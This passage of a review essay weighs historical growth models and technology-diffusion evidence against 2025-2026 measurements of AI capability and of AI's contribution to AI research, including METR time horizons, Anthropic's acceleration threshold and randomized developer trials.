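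Roodman does not believe in infinite output either. He suggests the equation leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up. Real economies invest in steps rather than continuously, a point Ord makes about AI research. People would also change how much they save and consume. Energy and natural resources are limited, and when Roodman added a resource that production depletes, the simulated economy began to explode and then collapsed to nothing. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of a large increase. The collapse is a reason not to treat the curve as a forecast of riches, though it depends on the assumption that nobody conserves or replaces the resource.

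His argument about steady growth is more persuasive. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and most forecasters assume that it will keep growing at a similar rate. But standard growth models produce constant growth only because economists build it in as an assumption. When population, capital and technology all depend on one another, the modelled economy normally either accelerates or shrinks. The past two centuries could therefore be a pause in a longer acceleration or the start of a slowdown, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

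### Growth as a series of eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that the growth rate was steady within each era and jumped from one era to the next. His later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives the doubling times as about 250,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 900 years for farmers and 15 years for the industrial economy. Each change of era took less time than one doubling had taken in the era before.

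If another change raised growth by a similar factor, between 60 and 250, Hanson expected the world economy to double in between a week and a month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter range fits his paper's preferred model, in which the economy is still moving into the industrial era and output will eventually double every 6.3 years. That model put the midpoint of the transition at 2020, when output should have been growing at about the average of the farming and industrial rates, or roughly 5.5% a year, but it has not grown at that rate.

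The timing is even less certain. The economy doubled about nine times in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so a transition might already be overdue. Hanson also considered an earlier era in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times, and by that comparison the next transition would come around 2075. The versions of his model give possible dates from 1963 to 2162. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century, and that claim rests on just two transitions within human history.

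Hanson's eras fit the data better than a single curve. The average error of his preferred model is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best smooth curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. But his model has more adjustable parameters, so it would fit better even if there were no real eras.

The warning people could expect depends on whether growth accelerates smoothly, as in Roodman's model, or in steps, as in Hanson's. If Roodman's model is right, the growth rate should already be rising. In Hanson's, ordinary growth gives almost no indication of the next step, because a new way of producing things starts as a tiny part of the economy. An investigator would have to look for a small sector already growing at the future rate. Even that would be a weak sign, since Hanson notes that fast-growing sectors nearly always slow down as they run into the limits of the surrounding economy.

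Hanson also explains why most inventions have not changed the growth rate. In IEEE Spectrum, he observes that no particular technology had a clear effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003. Each industry is a small part of the economy, and an improvement in one runs into diminishing returns elsewhere. Paid labour, by contrast, accounts for about two thirds of income in rich countries. He therefore thinks the most likely cause of another jump in growth is a machine that can do most human mental work, which he expected to come from copying the brain in software. His reasoning applies however the machine is built, as long as it can replace people in most jobs.

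### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil extended the argument beyond economic output. He argued that evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to create the next, so later stages come sooner. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. He accepted that any one technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a levelling off. But he expected a new technology to take over when the old one reached its limits, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He predicted that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

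His best evidence is the amount of computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, which grew exponentially through five technologies in the twentieth century, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Measuring it does not require deciding which events count as important. However, it measures an input, and making computers a thousand times cheaper does not make science or medicine advance a thousand times faster.

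His chart of milestones is weaker. It runs from the origin of life to the personal computer and compares how long ago each milestone happened with how long the next one took to follow. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line that leads to the present. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objected that anyone who drew such a chart in the past would have found that it pointed to their own time.

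A list of great events can seem to show acceleration if the historian remembers recent events better than old ones. Suppose a historian lists one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them shrink from 9,000 years to 900 to 90. A historian in 1700 could have made a list with the same gaps, and the acceleration would have seemed to peak in 1700.

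Critics also complained that Kurzweil had chosen the events himself to suit his theory. He replied in *The Singularity Is Near* by plotting 15 lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and finding much the same line. This is a good answer to that complaint, but it does not answer Kelly's, because the people who made the other lists also lived in the present and probably also remembered recent events better.

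The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected many of those lists, drew the opposite conclusion. He found that the milestones also fitted an S-curve whose midpoint was close to the present, so that the pace of change would soon start to fall. Kurzweil replied that one S-curve follows another. Past data can't settle this, since the first half of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Whether growth continues depends on whether engineers have a successor technology ready.

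The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter complained in a 2007 interview that Kurzweil's books mixed good and bad ideas so thoroughly that readers could hardly separate them. By 2023 Hofstadter said that progress in AI had frightened him and shaken his beliefs. He had changed his mind because of what the systems could do, although the historical charts had not improved.

Kelly's objection is weaker against Kurzweil's date of 2045 than against his milestones, because the date depends on a definite threshold and not on where a curve looks steep. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he estimated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today, though this treats computing power as if it were intelligence.

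### Tests on modern data

If a singularity were close, economic statistics might already show signs of it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He reasoned that growth would take off if computers and software could easily replace other goods and other inputs to production. As computers and software became cheaper, they would then take up a growing share of spending and come to dominate the economy. Under Baumol's effect, by contrast, spending shifts to whatever stays expensive.

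| Sign of an approaching singularity | Did Nordhaus find it in the US data? |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a larger share on goods whose prices fall fastest | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital's share of national income rises | Yes |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Yes |
| The price of capital goods falls faster and faster | No |
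| Wage growth speeds up | No |

Wages are on the list because each worker in his model has more and more capital to work with. The two signs he did find were developing slowly. At those rates, a singularity would still be many decades away, and he concluded that it was not near.

These tests are better than most arguments from trends, because Nordhaus worked out what the theory implied before he looked at the data. But they can only detect a change that has already spread through the economy, so they would miss an intelligence explosion inside a few laboratories. His data also come from before the spread of generative AI, and economists could usefully repeat the tests with newer data. They could check, for instance, whether workers' share of income is falling as fast as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where it falls far faster than Nordhaus observed.

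Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that American growth had slowed. He calculated that total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, but by only about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to about 1% a year in the following decade and then fell to 0.4%. In his view, the great inventions of the century before 1970, such as electric light, running water and the car, changed nearly every part of life and could do so only once. Later progress was concentrated in entertainment, communication and computing.

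The slowdown in growth that began around 2004 seems to be real, even though statistics miss some of the value of free services such as search engines. Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that US output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher without the slowdown, and most estimates of the missing value were far smaller. Gordon's figures do refute the idea that progress is accelerating everywhere. But his forecast that growth will stay slow assumes that no new invention will be as broad as electricity, and people disagree about whether AI will be.

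In *Additive Growth*, Thomas Philippon (2022) finds that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage as economists usually assume. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, growth is 2% in the first year but only 1% after fifty years, when productivity reaches 200. On this view, slowing percentage growth is normal, and history shows no tendency toward explosive growth in ordinary times.

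In the 2023 version of his series, however, Philippon finds breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when the yearly gain became larger. The last two dates roughly match the spread of steam and electricity. Like Hanson's eras, the breaks suggest that a rare technology can change the pace of growth with little sign in the earlier trend. But the gains after each break were still steady, which is far from a singularity.

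### Why electric factories took forty years

The history of electricity, as told in Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), is the best-known evidence that a great invention can take decades to affect productivity. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The share reached half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity growth surged during the 1920s. David found that the growth of electric motors could account for about half of that acceleration.

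A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts along the ceilings. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Factories had several storeys so that the machines could stand close to the engine. If a shaft broke, every machine on it stopped. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

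The large gains from electricity came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter buildings on a single floor, and switch off idle ones. That usually meant building a new factory. Owners whose old factories still worked had good reason to wait, especially while electricity was expensive, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new kind. The delay was therefore largely a sensible financial decision, and better motors alone would not have ended it.

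David was writing about computers as much as about electricity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had written, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David suggested that firms were still using computers the way early factories had used electric motors, which they attached to the old shafts. His explanation looked right when productivity growth recovered in the mid-1990s, after firms had reorganised their stock-keeping and supply around computers. The gains came late, as the comparison with electricity suggested, but the recovery lasted only about a decade, which was shorter than the comparison implied.

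*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how the delay appears in productivity statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells 100 units a year, then has ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around a new technology. Sales fall to 90. Official statistics record a 10% fall in productivity because they don't count the better way of working that the firm has also produced. If the firm later sells 120 units with the same staff, the statistics record a large jump, although part of it is the return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, in the J shape that gives the paper its title.

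They used the stock-market value of firms to estimate these hidden investments. After including those related to computers and software, they found that US productivity was 15.9% higher by the end of 2017 than official figures showed. The theory is a good reason not to dismiss a technology because its first decade looks poor in the statistics. It is also easy to abuse, since a useless technology would produce the same dip. Only the later rise, or independent evidence that firms are building something of value, can distinguish a useful technology from a useless one.

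### Whether the delays have shortened

For *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Differences in adoption delays between countries were large enough to account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

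The 45 years are the time until a technology arrives in a country, not until most people there use it. Comin and Mestieri later measured the two separately and found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, but falling further behind in how much they used it after that. So a technology can reach every country quickly and still leave most of the world's work unchanged for a long time.

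For the countries that led each technology, the length of the delay depends on the starting date. The table gives two for each.

| Technology | First working form | First widely practical form | Sign of wide use | Years from each start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Watt's patent, 1769 | Largest effect on British productivity, after 1850 | About 140 and 80 |
| Electricity | Faraday's generator, 1831 | Edison's power station, 1882 | Half of US factory power, about 1920 | About 90 and 40 |
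| Computers | ENIAC, 1945 | Altair personal computer, 1975 | In half of US homes, 2000 | 55 and 25 |
| Internet | ARPANET, 1969 | Public World Wide Web, 1991 | Half of US adults online, 2000 | 31 and 9 |

The delays shorten in either case, partly because newer technologies build on older ones. Edison's customers needed new wires in the street and in the walls, whereas the internet reached homes that already had telephone lines and, increasingly, computers. Chatbots, in turn, reached people who were already online.

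But the table judges wide use of steam and electricity by their role in production, and wide use of computers and the internet by ownership or access. Buying a computer is much quicker than rebuilding a business around one. If wide use meant a lasting effect on productivity, the delay for computers would be longer, and it would be hard to say when the internet came into wide use. There is strong evidence that people get new technologies sooner, but much weaker evidence that firms reorganise around them sooner.

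### Few cases and poor data

The long-run record contains only two clear accelerations in growth, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which are too few for any statistical method to extract a reliable rule. Roodman's curve and Hanson's eras use more data points, but those points describe the same two events.

Most of the early data points are also partly guesses. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Roodman relies on three population estimates from a single 1960 article and assigns everyone a subsistence income of $400 a year. He fills in most incomes before 1500 by interpolation. The ancient part of his output series therefore mainly reflects population. Kremer argues that large errors matter less than they seem, because early growth was close to zero on any estimate. This defends the claim that growth accelerated, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a smooth curve and a series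 of jumps, which depends on the details.

The data on adoption are much better, but they describe technologies that could not help install themselves. An electric motor, for example, could not plan a new factory or teach the foreman how to run it. A capable AI system could move a firm's records into new software, write the instructions and answer the staff's questions, which would shorten part of the delay that David described. But it could not give an owner a reason to scrap a building that still worked. How much faster AI spreads than electricity did will depend on how much of the delay came from work that AI can do, and we cannot test that with any earlier technology.

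## Measurements of AI capability and of AI's part in AI research

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from measurements of today's systems. Researchers have good data on how fast AI is improving, but only for a limited range of tasks. Data on how much of the improvement AI itself causes come almost entirely from the companies that build AI, and much of the most informative material is secret.

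### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which describes an AI system's ability by how long the tasks it can do take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI system then attempts each task six times. Systems usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

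When a system with a two-hour horizon completes a task that takes a person two hours, it usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On an earlier set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each work on one.

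The people METR pays are new to the code they work on, and someone who knew it well would often be much faster. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-measured 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The table gives five of the results with their 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
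|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Later models still scored far higher. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and warns that the number is noisy. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

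The horizon's growth rate depends on the period measured. METR calculated that the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the older set, METR had estimated a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The new set lowered the estimated horizon for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which shortened the doubling time to 89 days although the models had not changed. The horizon has certainly grown very fast, and probably faster since 2024, but the difference between 89 and 109 days deserves little weight.

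### How quickly the tests run out

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails. The January set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the lengths of the rest. The newest models could already do most of the set. When a system succeeds at nearly every task, the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest available tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move the crossing a long way.

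METR had doubled the number of long tasks in January, partly to prevent this, but had to add the warning a little over three months later. Most tests of AI have this problem. A test is informative while systems get some of it right, but it can't measure further progress once they get nearly all of it right. Researchers then write a harder test, so any long-term record of progress has to combine results from different tests.

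METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

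This allows a rough check of the two trends. Astra came out about nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. A horizon of 5.3 hours would have grown to about 48 hours by then if it doubled every 89 days, and to about 15 hours if it doubled every 196 days. A working week of 40 hours is much closer to the faster trend. The comparison uses two different sets of tasks, so it can't distinguish a doubling time of 89 days from one of, say, 110, but it is strong evidence against a return to the slower pace.

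### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests, so it depends less on any single test. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Its later estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI gets a similar figure from its own version of the index. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI measured 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate, but the versions and periods differ, so it is weak evidence of a further acceleration.

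A steady rise on this index still means exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, as a rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days. The two measures therefore show much the same trend, but they are not fully independent because they cover some of the same models and use some of the same kinds of test.

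AI progress can evidently speed up a lot without AI doing the research. The pace increased in 2024, yet Cunningham and colleagues noted that in February 2025 there was still no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Something else must have caused most of the increase. One possible cause is that developers were learning to train models to reason at length before answering.

### From tests to real research

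Unlike most research, METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

The November update therefore included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two such tasks. In one, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. This method works well when a computer can check an answer at once, but it is harder to use when success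 is vague or takes months to appear, as with choosing a research direction.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on the index.

The best data on real research come from OpenAI, which tracks how often its AI agents complete tasks for its researchers without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November, gives these estimates for 2026.

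| Human time the task would take | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The success rate will understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks to avoid.

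Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, uses such data to argue that the famous charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. METR had expected a gap, because an expert who knows a project works faster than a newcomer, but only of up to about tenfold.

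Naam argues convincingly that an AI system with a horizon of a week on METR's tasks can't reliably do a week of a researcher's work, or even an hour of it. He is less convincing about the trend. In September he had read OpenAI's first figures as roughly flat, but the updated figures show that agents were more successful at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had been at two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At that modest success rate, the length of task more than doubled in seven months. Naam now claims that growth at 80% success was much slower than forecasts implied, which may also be true. AI could be getting better quickly at producing a useful attempt but only slowly at producing work that nobody has to check.

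The first of these is already valuable for AI research. A researcher can start ten attempts and keep the two that work, provided that checking them takes little effort. It helps less in deciding what to attempt. iXBT reports that OpenAI's specialists attributed most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on pretraining said they had developed solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

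### What the companies say about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several figures on how far AI has taken over their research. They chose the definitions and did the measuring themselves, and both have commercial reasons to look advanced.

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. It also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

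The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of research speed, because a model can write most of the code while people do most of the thinking. The amount of code is a slightly better measure. Bottlenecks limit that amount, just as they limit economic output. If coding takes half of researchers' time and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, instantaneous coding would only double the code they write. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses this kind of limit to reason about Anthropic's output.

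Clark put the increase in code per researcher at almost tenfold, far above the limit in this example. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or researchers now write a lot of code they would not have bothered to write before. The second is very plausible. When code takes little effort to write, people test ideas they would previously have dismissed, and most of those ideas are probably worse than the ones they would have tested anyway.

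OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures make the claim seem generous, since agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of tasks of four to eight hours. But the definition allows for human direction, so a system that needs help with most of its work could still meet it.

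Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, their estimate with Claude Mythos 5 was about six times. METR got these figures partly from informal Slack polls and gave them little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate such effects. OpenAI researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are still opinions, but people may think harder about what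 they would give up than about how many times more productive they are.

### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for AI-driven progress with two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Overall capability must be improving, or Anthropic must expect it to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

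In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had produced a large speed-up, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, found that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two times, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a value above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

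By early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cotra quotes its prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors, as stating that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. A prospectus has to warn investors about things that could happen, so this statement is weaker than a finding that the pace has doubled, but it does show that Anthropic no longer considered the possibility remote.

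The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. They measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

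Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's judgement, based on more than the index, that the current pace was between 1.3 and 3 times that of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated that AI could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

Together, these two numbers imply slightly less than a doubling caused by AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Applying the same share to the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads Anthropic's policy as requiring only that AI plausibly explain the doubling, and thinks the company has crossed the threshold. On METR's figures, it is possible but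 far from certain that the company has done so.

The result also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Three unreleased models that finished training between July and October make a lasting acceleration look more likely, although three is a small sample. The distinction matters because a single jump could come from one good idea or one unusually large model, whereas a feedback loop should keep raising the pace.

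METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in less tidy work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the figures could understate future acceleration if AI takes over more kinds of research. Anthropic's researchers said that AI still acted mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

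Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra writes that this included METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed in response with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions because the details would help other companies go faster, and promised a report from Anthropic itself. Naam called the secrecy irresponsible. McCandlish's reason is serious if the methods do speed up research, but the redactions leave the public to take METR's word for the most important number in the assessment.

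### How much faster researchers would have to be

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger effect on researchers, because people are only one input. In Cotra's analysis, AI capability depends on the computing power used for training and on better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps contributing the same amount, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

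Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that speed would take nine times as much labour. She raises this to roughly ten times because ideas also get harder to find.

She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because her answer depends on assuming that the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. If it rose with labour to the power 0.7 instead, tripling it would take less than five times as much labour. But her calculation explains how employees could report such large gains while the company's progress only doubled, a difference one would expect if experiments are a bottleneck.

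### Separating AI's contribution from other causes

A rise in measured AI capability does not reveal its cause. AI companies have been using more AI in their research, but they have also been buying more chips and data and hiring more people. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Companies can use that revenue to pay for more computing power, and the capability curve would look the same if the added computing power alone had sped up progress over those years.

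METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, but computing power used for experiments could also have contributed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though the analysis leaves open how much came from AI. He also points out that Anthropic started behind its rivals. A company catching up can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have found. This would explain why Anthropic's pace nearly doubled while the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at about the same rate. Another explanation is that the public index does not include Anthropic's unreleased models.

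Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration concerns the effect of better AI on research when other inputs stay the same, so a laboratory would have to measure that effect. It could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using the newest model or teams using last year's, and give each team the same staff, time and computing power for experiments. It would then compare how much each team reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups would be due to the AI.

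METR has tried a small version of this test, in which people used either a newer or an older Claude model to make the same training program run faster. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), those with the newer model matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment isolates the model's effect on one automatically scored task. A full test would have to run for months, let the teams choose what to work on, and stop them from copying one another's discoveries, which a company racing its rivals would be reluctant to do.

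## Controlled experiments on AI and skilled work

Randomly choosing who gets AI, or which tasks they may use it on, lets researchers separate its effect from what people would have achieved without it, which is hard to do with staff surveys and company records. Researchers have run such experiments with programmers and with beginners in a biology laboratory. They have also given AI agents research problems to solve alone, which is a more direct test of whether AI could speed up its own development.

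### METR's trials of software developers

The best-known trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They described each task before it was randomly assigned, so they could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

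The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting savings of nearly 40%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. This is a good reason to distrust the speed-ups that laboratory staff report about themselves.

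Researchers at METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had unwritten conventions that the AI did not take into account. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and often had to clean up the code they did accept. They also expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. These conditions are unusual, and someone starting a small new project might have gained a lot from AI.

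METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
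| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it. But both of the later confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

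A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back the tasks on which AI would save the most time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves no time on eight of them but cuts the other two to one hour each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 82. If the developer holds back those two tasks, the trial will show no saving.

Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. It concluded that AI was likely speeding these developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much.

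One alternative METR proposed was to give everyone the same fixed task. It later used this design to test two Claude models, and people with the newer one worked 1.8 times as fast. A fixed task stops developers from holding back work that suits AI, but the researchers who choose the task may pick something AI is unusually good at.

Self-reported gains have become very large. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median AI user estimated that AI made them three times as fast. Looking back, users thought it had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

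### Coding assistants in companies

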